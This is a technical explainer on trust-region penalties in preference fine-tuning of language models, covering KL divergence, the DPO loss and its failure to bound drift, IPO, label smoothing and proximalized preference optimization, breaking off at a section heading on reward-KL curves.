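# Trust-Region Penalties and Token-Level Constraints in Preference Fine-Tuning

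## Preference data, token probabilities and distance between models

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training that shifts the model towards answers that people prefer, or that a second model standing in for people rates highly. Developers usually limit this shift, because recorded preferences are an imperfect guide to quality and because the starting model has skills worth keeping. Some methods penalize distance from the starting model, some limit the size of each update, and some restrict how far the probabilities of individual words may move. Writers call all of these "trust region" methods, though the term first meant only the limit on an update. Each method needs a measure of how far apart two language models are, and that measure is based on the probabilities the models assign to text.

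### How a model gives an answer a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the vocabulary size on the order of 10,000 to 100,000. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a special end-of-sequence token.

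The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, also known as the prefix. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make an answer with probability 0.36. Long answers have minute probabilities even when every step is a safe bet: 200 tokens at 0.9 each give less than one in a billion. For this reason the field works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and with ratios between two models' probabilities for the same answer. The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that chooses actions, and in this setting the policy is the language model in training.

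Training sets these probabilities in stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the network to raise the probability of each next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on a much smaller set of prompts with good answers, where it is usually computed only on the answer's tokens. Preference fine-tuning follows. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the combined effect of fine-tuning with one prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B outputs George W. Bush's name and then continues with stray facts about governors, executive orders and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base, outputs the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

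The amounts of training data have changed a good deal since InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the classic recipe. Lambert reports that it used about 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts with compared answers, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million supervised examples and about a million preference pairs, followed by a short run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. Leading models in 2026 go through many such rounds. The order of the stages still matters because the model that supervised fine-tuning produces usually serves as the reference model, the fixed point from which developers measure how far preference training has moved the policy.

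### Preference pairs and rewards

A supervised fine-tuning example gives the model an answer to imitate. A preference pair also shows it what to avoid, because the pair contains two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. The better answer is usually called the chosen answer, $y_c$, and the other the rejected answer, $y_r$.

To turn such labels into a quantity that training can maximise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that a judge's choice is a noisy reflection of the difference:

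$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance.

This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, and we cannot tell from a set of pairs whether both answers were good or both were poor. The formula also implies a single ranking. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, it predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. Real judges can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation, which seems fair.

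There are two ways to train on such data. The older one first fits a reward model, typically a language model with an added final layer that outputs a single number. Its loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, which is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 higher than the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy, which generates answers for the reward model to score. Each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually after subtracting a penalty from the score for distance from the reference model.

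The newer approach trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), replaces the reward with the log-ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's. The margin is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's. DPO multiplies this margin by a weight and applies the same sigmoid to the result.

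*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with classic reinforcement learning, which keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO keeps two. The survey rates DPO as more stable and as needing fewer computing resources, but weaker on prompts unlike those in the training data. For questions of distance between models, the two methods differ most in the source of their answers. Reinforcement learning scores answers generated by the current policy, whereas standard DPO trains on a fixed collection, so its loss contains log-ratios only for the answers in that collection.

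### KL divergence in both directions

The standard measure of distance between two models is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. The value is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. The average weights each answer by its probability under the first distribution.

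The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, usually called reverse KL, is the average log-ratio over answers sampled from the policy. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over answers sampled from the reference model. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, instead use "reverse" for the version with the reference model first, so the order of the symbols is a safer guide than the name.

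Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model produces A and B about equally often and almost never produces C. One policy now almost always produces A, while another produces C 30% of the time.

| | A | B | C | Reverse KL (policy first) | Forward KL (reference first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | | |
| Narrow policy | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
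| Stray policy | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.31 |

The two directions rank the policies in opposite order. Under reverse KL, the stray policy is farther away because of C, which contributes 0.30 × log 30, or 1.02 nats, before the small negative terms for A and B. Under forward KL, C has a weight of only 0.01 and adds little to the distance. The narrow policy is farther away in this direction because it gives B so little probability, which contributes 0.49 × log 49, or 1.91 nats.

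A policy that never gives B has an infinite forward KL, but its reverse KL stays modest. Even a policy that always answers A has a reverse KL of only log 2, or 0.69 nats, from this reference model. If instead the reference model gave C zero probability, any use of C by the policy would make the reverse KL infinite. Reverse KL therefore heavily penalises answers the reference model would hardly ever give, but only lightly penalises the loss of answers it often gives. Forward KL has the opposite bias. Researchers call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering".

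*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) makes the forward case exact. If the first distribution gives a group of answers total probability $a$ and the second gives it $b$, the forward KL is at least

$$a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b},$$

which grows without limit as $b$ approaches zero. For the narrow policy and answer B, this bound already accounts for 1.569 of the 1.571 nats.

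Both directions of KL occur in ordinary training. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning minimise the forward KL from the data to the model, since this is equivalent, up to a constant, to maximising the average log-probability of the data. Aboulalaâ links this objective to the implausible tokens that are a familiar weakness of sampled text. A model that must cover everything in its data keeps some probability on such tokens, and if they hold 3% of the total at each step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly include one.

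The penalty subtracted from the reward in reinforcement learning is normally the reverse KL to the reference model. Minimising either direction of KL alone would return the policy to the reference model, but Tang and Munos show that the two directions lead to different best policies once a reward favours moving away from it. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports an advantage for reverse KL when training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, and suggests that forward KL kept the model's choices too random for such problems. This result covers only one small model and one kind of task, and forward KL could well do better on tasks where variety matters.

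### From whole answers to single tokens

Nobody can list every possible answer, so the sum in the definition of KL looks out of reach. The chain rule makes it manageable. It splits the divergence over whole answers into divergences over next tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x,y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

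The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}$ means an average over prefixes sampled from the policy. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives the proof for two policies. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. The term for position $t$ depends only on the tokens up to $t$, and the probabilities of everything afterwards sum to one and drop out. For a given prefix, the average log-ratio of the next token is the next-token KL, which is then averaged over prefixes.

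Take a yes-or-no question and answers of exactly two tokens, a word and a punctuation mark. The reference model is indifferent at every step.

| Step | Policy | Reference model | Next-token KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token: "Yes" or "No" | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.368 |
| After "Yes": full stop or exclamation mark | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.020 |
| After "No": full stop or exclamation mark | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.495 |

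The policy reaches the second row 90% of the time and the third 10% of the time, so the total is 0.368 + 0.9 × 0.020 + 0.1 × 0.495 = 0.436 nats. Computing KL directly over the four complete answers gives the same figure. The policy's probabilities for these answers are 0.54, 0.36, 0.095 and 0.005, and the reference model gives each 0.25.

The weights in that sum are easy to get wrong. The largest next-token difference in the table follows "No", which the policy seldom generates, so it adds little. If the prefixes came from the reference model, which generates "No" half the time, the same three numbers would add up to 0.625. This is not the whole-answer KL in either direction, since the forward KL here is 0.936. As *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out, the prefixes must come from whichever distribution comes first in the KL, so choosing a direction for the whole-answer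 KL also determines which model's answers to average over. A loss defined token by token, rather than derived from a whole-answer KL, can combine either direction with any source of text.

Shortcuts for computing the sum also have drawbacks. *Continual adaptation for efficient machine communication* (2019), which dealt with image captions, replaced the average over prefixes with the single path of most probable tokens. In the example, this gives 0.388 and misses the branch after "No". Trainers of language models more often sample answers from the policy and average their log-ratios, which is correct on average but noisy. The log-ratio of a single answer can be negative, as it is here for "No" with a full stop (−0.97), although the divergence itself never can. The chain rule gives the size of the divergence, but for its gradient, Tang and Munos show that treating each position separately leaves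 out the effect of an early token on all the later ones.

### What "trust region" can mean

In numerical optimisation, a trust region is the area around the current point where a local approximation is reliable. Work on language models has extended the term to several constraints that differ in three ways.

The distance can be measured from the reference model, which normally stays fixed, or from the previous policy, an earlier state of the model in training that usually wrote the current batch of answers. Limiting how far each update moves from the previous policy does not limit the total distance from the starting point. For example, suppose a policy chooses between two answers, starts at 50% for the first and moves up one percentage point per update until it reaches 99%. Each of the 49 updates moves it at most 0.0032 nats, and these distances add up to about 0.02 nats, but the final policy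 is 0.64 nats from the starting one.

A limit on KL divergence from the reference model can apply to the whole answer or to each token. The whole-answer KL is a sum over tokens, so it tends to grow with length. An average of 0.01 nats per token over 500 tokens gives 5 nats. A policy can reach the same total at a single position by always choosing a token to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.7%. A limit on the total treats the two cases alike, while a limit at each token would allow the first and prevent the second. Unlike the usual penalty on whole-answer KL from the reference model, clipping, a common device in reinforcement learning, typically works on single tokens and compares the policy with the previous policy.

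The restraint can be either a penalty or a hard bound. A penalty multiplies the distance by a weight, usually written $\beta$, and subtracts the result from the reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a move of 5 nats incurs a penalty of 0.5, so the move is still worthwhile if it raises the reward by more than that. A hard bound of 2 nats rules the move out whatever the gain. Lambert describes much research in the field as deciding how to use a "KL budget", which suggests a bound, though the objective he gives contains a penalty. In the idealised problem, where the policy can be any distribution, the two are closely related, since for every bound that restricts the policy, some weight leads to the same best policy. However, that weight depends on the reward. If a developer multiplies every reward by ten and leaves $\beta$ unchanged, the penalty is a tenth as strong relative to the reward, while a bound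 of 2 nats still stops the policy at the same distance.

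## The penalty for leaving the reference model

Written out, the usual objective of reinforcement learning with a penalty for distance from the reference model is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

In practice the trainer samples an answer, subtracts $\beta$ times its log-ratio from its reward, and passes the result to a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO). According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty is meant to keep the policy among answers on which the reward model is accurate and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

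The same paper correctly derives the DPO loss from this objective. DPO inherits the restraint only under conditions that real preference data rarely meet, though many writers treat the derivation as sufficient.

### The best policy under the penalty

Take one prompt and drop $x$ from the notation. With the KL divergence written as an average log-ratio, the objective equals

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

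The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

and the objective becomes $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only solution. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, presents the problem in this way, as the task of matching a reweighted copy of the reference model.

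Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.40 | 0 |
| $\beta=5$ | 0.640 | 0.223 | 0.136 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 | 1.02 | 0.335 |
| $\beta=0.2$ | 0.0003 | 0.013 | 0.986 | 1.99 | 2.22 |

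The formula multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is their difference in reward. C starts at odds of 1 to 7 against A, and its reward is 2 higher. At $\beta=1$ the factor is 7.4, which puts C just ahead. At $\beta=0.2$ the factor is about 22,000. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

Lowering $\beta$ further changes little here. A policy that always gives C has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.30 nats, from the reference model, and the optimal policy can't exceed that at any $\beta$. The limit is much higher in a language model, because the reference model may give the best answer a probability of $e^{-100}$ or less.

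### When a penalty and a budget agree

With a hard budget $K$, the task is to maximise the average reward subject to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le K$. Let $\pi_\beta$ be the best policy under the penalty and $K_\beta$ its divergence. Since no policy scores higher on the penalised objective, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r]-\beta\big(K_\beta-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big).$$

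For any policy within the budget $K_\beta$, the bracket is zero or positive, so the policy's expected reward cannot exceed that of $\pi_\beta$. The penalised optimum therefore also solves the budget problem when the budget equals its own divergence. In the example, $\beta=1$ and a budget of 0.335 nats give the same policy.

The reverse also holds if the policy can be any distribution. Differentiating the solution shows that its divergence changes with $\beta$ at the rate $-\mathrm{Var}(r)/\beta^3$, where the variance is taken under $\pi_\beta$. The divergence rises smoothly from 0 towards 2.30 nats as $\beta$ falls, so each budget between those values has exactly one matching weight. Budgets of 2.30 nats or more do not bind. The weight $\beta$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the budget, meaning the extra reward per extra nat. Another 0.01 nats adds about 0.01 of reward at a budget of 0.335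 nats, but only about 0.002 at 2.22 nats.

With many prompts, a single $\beta$ matches a budget on the average divergence but not a budget on each prompt. If we add a second prompt with the same reference probabilities and rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, then at $\beta=1$ the policy moves 0.335 nats on the first prompt and only 0.002 on the second. An average budget of 0.169 nats gives the same solution, but a budget of 0.169 nats on every prompt would allow less divergence on the first prompt and much more on the second.

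The correspondence is slightly weaker still for real networks. The inequality above holds for any set of policies, but the reverse argument needs a set that contains every mixture of its members. The distributions one network can represent do not form such a set, so some budgets may have no matching $\beta$. Developers use both kinds of setting anyway. For example, Rafailov and colleagues ran PPO with KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12, and DPO with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5.

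### From the penalty to the DPO loss

The solution turns rewards into a policy. DPO uses it in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The sum $Z(x)$ is out of reach for a language model, but the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, in which the two copies of $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancel. The modelled probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer is then $\sigma(\beta m)$, where $m$ is the margin:

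$$m=\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}.$$

DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and minimises the negative log-probability of the recorded choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta m).$$

For the gradient, the derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and $u=\beta m$ contributes a factor $\beta$. The reference model is fixed, so its terms vanish:

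$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r|x)\big].$$

A step against this gradient makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is the probability that the model currently gives to preferring the rejected answer. It is 0.5 at the start, when the policy and reference model are identical, and shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simple version of the loss without this factor could make the language model degenerate.

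### What beta does in DPO

$\beta$ multiplies a divergence in the original objective, but the DPO loss has no divergence term, and $\beta$ multiplies the margin $m$ instead. For the modelled preference to reach 0.9, $\beta m$ must equal log 9, or 2.20. That requires a margin of 2.2 nats at $\beta=1$, about 22 at 0.1 and about 220 at 0.01. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising forum posts.

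A margin of 22 nats means that the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have grown by a factor of $9^{10}$, or 3.5 billion, but the change per token is small. If both answers have 200 tokens and contribute equally to the margin, each token's log-probability moves by an average of 0.055 nats. At $\beta=0.01$ the average is 0.55 nats, enough to change a typical token's probability by a factor of 1.7.

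A smaller $\beta$ therefore requires more movement from the reference model before the loss levels off, but $\beta$ does not cap the policy's divergence. *SP^2DPO* (2026) likewise describes $\beta$ as a scale on the margin, and argues for setting it separately for each pair, based on the kind of preference and how reliable it is.

### Whether DPO keeps the policy close

Xiao and colleagues say that KL regularisation, in both reinforcement learning and DPO, keeps the policy within a specified distance of the reference model. The reasoning behind this common view is that the penalised objective has its optimum at a moderate distance from the reference model and the DPO loss has the same optimum, so training on that loss leads the policy there.

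Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove the second step under two conditions in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The two optima coincide whenever some finite reward function fits the preferences best, even if the preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. The data must also cover every answer the reference model can give, or the loss has other minima besides the shared one. Ordinary preference data usually fail both conditions.

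Coverage fails because a typical dataset contains only two of the enormous number of possible answers to a prompt. The loss depends on the policy only through the margin between those two, so lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. Both policies in the next table have a margin of log 4, or 1.39 nats, and a DPO loss of 0.626 at $\beta=0.1$.

| | Chosen | Rejected | One stray answer | All others | KL from reference (nats) |
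|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.6999 | 0 |
| First policy | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.5499 | 0.11 |
| Second policy | 0.02 | 0.0025 | 0.2776 | 0.6999 | 2.15 |

The second policy gives the chosen answer a tenth of its former probability and moves more than a quarter of the total probability to an answer that appears in no comparison. With $\beta=0.1$, an explicit penalty would be 0.215 for this policy and 0.011 for the first, because the penalty averages over answers that the policy itself generates, including the uncompared one. DPO does not penalize the difference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove the general point with three equally likely answers, two of which appear in the data. Any split of probability between that pair and the third answer is optimal, provided the ratio within the pair is right.

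Several groups have observed the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers falling together in DPO training, and *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) lists their explanations. One group points to similar internal representations of the paired answers, so that lowering the probability of one also lowers the other's. Another finds that the two probabilities change at unequal rates. A third describes a "squeezing effect" of softmax when training lowers the probability of an unlikely answer. Guo, Li and Chen add that both answers start far more probable than meaningless text, so general forgetting tends to lower both, and once the margin between them is wide there is no incentive to restore them.

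These explanations seem compatible. The form of the loss permits the fall, and the details of training determine whether it occurs. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO gradient into a part that raises the probability of the chosen answer and a part that lowers that of the rejected one. The same weight multiplies both parts, so lowering the rejected answer's probability is as good a way to reduce the loss as raising the chosen one's. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a case in which a restricted set of policies extrapolates wrongly to answers outside the data and lowers the probability of preferred answers as a side effect. It concludes that DPO needs a large $\beta$ to avoid overfitting, which makes it learn less from the preferences, and proposes adding a chi-squared divergence to the penalty.

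The other condition, a finite best-fitting reward, fails when every pair has one fixed winner. If a share $q$ of judges prefers the first of two answers, the average DPO loss is smallest where $\sigma(\beta m)=q$, so that

$$m=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

For $q=0.8$ and $\beta=0.1$ the best margin is 13.9 nats, and $\beta$ controls the distance from the reference model. For $q=1$ the best margin is infinite at every positive $\beta$. The loss keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability goes to zero, and in a two-answer problem the policy ends up always giving the preferred answer. In terms of the original objective, the fitted reward difference is infinite, so dividing it by a larger $\beta$ still gives an infinite margin.

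Real judges disagree, but most pairs in preference datasets have only one label, which can't show disagreement. Even with three labels per pair, if judges prefer the better answer 80% of the time, all three labels will favour it 51% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested how DPO handles unanimous labels using three answers, A, B and C, with one label per pair. A beat both others, and B beat C. After 18,000 training steps, the DPO policy put all its probability on A at every penalty weight they tried.

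"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" also explains why RLHF is less prone than DPO to overfitting one-sided preference labels. RLHF trains a separate reward model, which in practice underfits these labels and returns finite rewards, so the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO loses this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model.

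Some evidence also favors DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward, and measured divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. DPO reached higher rewards than PPO at every KL value. The classifier's comparisons gave each pair a fixed winner, so the best margin was infinite in theory, but training still produced good policies at low divergence. It may have helped that all the answers came from the reference model, with four for each of 25,000 prompts. The experiment shows that DPO can stay close to the reference model on a small task with dense data, but it doesn't show that DPO's loss ensures this.

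### Keeping the margin finite

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which keeps the penalised objective but replaces the reward with the probability that an answer beats one drawn from the data distribution $\mu$. This probability cannot exceed 1, so even an answer that is certain to win has a bounded advantage. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the same reason for choosing IPO over DPO, whose implicit reward can grow until it overwhelms the KL term.

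The solution has the familiar form, $\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{p(y\succ\mu)/\beta}$, where $p(y\succ\mu)$ is the answer's average win probability. For recorded pairs it leads to a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

IPO's target margin is 5 nats at $\beta=0.1$ and 50 at $\beta=0.01$, and the gradient changes sign when the margin exceeds the target. If two answers start out equally likely and one is always preferred, IPO gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.52 at $\beta=5$, 0.62 at $\beta=1$ and 0.993 at $\beta=0.1$. In the three-answer test, minimizing the loss at $\beta=1$ with a uniform reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

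Label smoothing achieves something similar within DPO. The trainer assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong and minimises

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m).$$

The second term grows with the margin, so the minimum for a unanimous pair is at a finite margin of $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. The best margins at $\beta=0.1$, in nats, are as follows.

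| Share of labels for the winner | DPO | DPO with 10% smoothing | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 13.9 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.90 | 22.0 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 21.1 | 4.9 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 22.0 | 5.0 |

The same $\beta$ evidently means different things in DPO and IPO, so comparing them at equal $\beta$ gives little evidence about which is better.

Early stopping, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention as a standard precaution, leaves the loss unchanged and ends training before the margin grows too large. It works better than one might expect, given that the optimal margin is infinite. If each step moves the margin in proportion to the gradient, the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ soon slows the margin's growth so that it is logarithmic in the number of steps. Doubling a long run then adds only about $\log 2/\beta$, or 6.9 nats at $\beta=0.1$. The drawback is that the final distance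 depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on $\beta$.

IPO's target is a change relative to the reference model, so a pair that the reference model orders badly may stay in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that correcting the order requires the target $1/(2\beta)$ to exceed the reference model's bias towards the rejected answer. If that bias is 8 nats and the target is 5, a perfectly trained policy still favours the rejected answer by 3 nats. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that IPO's optimum also depends on how the compared answers were sampled, because an answer's average win probability changes with the answers it is compared with.

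More seriously, IPO, label smoothing and early stopping do not address coverage. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio of two answers' probabilities but not either probability itself. The two policies in the earlier table also have equal IPO losses.

### Restoring the missing part of the regulariser

Guo and colleagues trace the coverage problem to a term that DPO computes on too few answers. They prove that, when averaged over all pairs of answers from the data distribution $\mu$, the DPO loss has the same gradient as

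$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{B}(\tfrac12)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{B}(\sigma(\beta\ell_1-\beta\ell_2))\big)\Big].$$

Here $s(y)$ is an answer's average win probability minus one half, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the log-ratios of the two answers, and $\mathcal{B}(p)$ is a coin flip that lands heads with probability $p$. The first term raises the probability of winning answers and lowers that of losing ones. The second term, the regulariser, penalises any difference between the two log-ratios and does not use preference labels. If $\mu$ gives every answer nonzero probability, this penalty is zero only when the policy equals the reference model.

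Ordinary DPO estimates the regulariser from the labelled pairs alone. Computing it over all possible answers is impossible, so Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) treats all unlabelled answers as one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total for the labelled answers. In the version for preference pairs, the loss treats every comparison between a labelled answer and the hyper response as a tie. The chosen and rejected answers can no longer both become less likely without a penalty, since both would then differ from the hyper response.

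These ties also keep the margin finite. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, the penalty for breaking its tie grows without limit, while the gain from the labelled pair levels off. Guo and colleagues prove that an optimum exists if the regulariser's weight $\alpha$ is at least $1/\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the share of $\mu$ given to labelled answers. For one pair of long answers with $\eta=0.5$, $\beta=0.1$ and the minimum $\alpha$, the optimum derived from their loss raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 5.3 nats and lowers the rejected answer's by the same amount.

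However, the repair does not limit the KL divergence. Any single long answer has a tiny probability, so the hyper response holds nearly all the probability under both models and its log-ratio stays close to zero. PRO therefore keeps the labelled answers near their reference probabilities but places almost no constraint on how the policy divides the remaining probability among unlabelled answers. Guo and colleagues accept that PRO cannot tell unlabelled answers apart, but reply that their total probability is fixed and that most start out too improbable to matter even after a moderate rise. That is a reasonable expectation about training, but it does not guarantee that any particular unlabelled answer will stay improbable.

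The PRO experiments support the narrower claim. With Pythia-6.9B, the Anthropic-HH dialogue data and $\beta=0.1$, DPO's answers became much longer during training and its win rate against the preferred answers fell sharply, while PRO's length and win rate stayed steady. PRO also raised the probabilities of preferred answers. However, length is an indirect sign of drift, and answers also grew from 113.6 to 235.6 under Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which scores single answers and so should not suffer from DPO's indifference to joint shifts.

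Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the UltraFeedback data, trying several values of $\beta$ for every method and reporting the best results. The pairwise version of PRO scored 29.0 against DPO's 19.2 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 6.06 against 5.52 on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench. DPO was slightly ahead on ARC, a set of science questions, with 61.8 against 61.3.

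The most telling result on the role of $\beta$ comes from a harder test, in which 99% of the desired answers in the Anthropic-HH data were discarded and the Pythia model was trained on single answers labelled good or bad. PRO's win rate fell to 5.57%, and the model's output contained many repeated and meaningless tokens. Raising $\beta$ tenfold and then a hundredfold did not solve the problem. Raising $\alpha$, the weight on the regulariser itself, from 2.5 to 17.5 brought the win rate to 57.21%.

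## How quality changes with distance from the reference model

The right weight for a penalty depends on how the quality of a model's answers changes as training moves the model away from the reference model. To measure this, researchers train the model several times with different penalty weights, or save checkpoints during one run. They then estimate each version's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. A method's reward-KL frontier is the best reward it reaches at each KL divergence. Researchers also report these frontiers for methods with two reference penalties or a penalty at every token.

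The shape of the curve depends on which reward is plotted against KL. Training maximises a proxy reward, usually a reward model's score, which stands in for a better measure of quality called the gold reward. The proxy reward normally keeps rising with KL, while the gold reward often rises at first and then falls. Researchers call the stage where the two diverge overoptimisation.

### The curve under reinforcement learning

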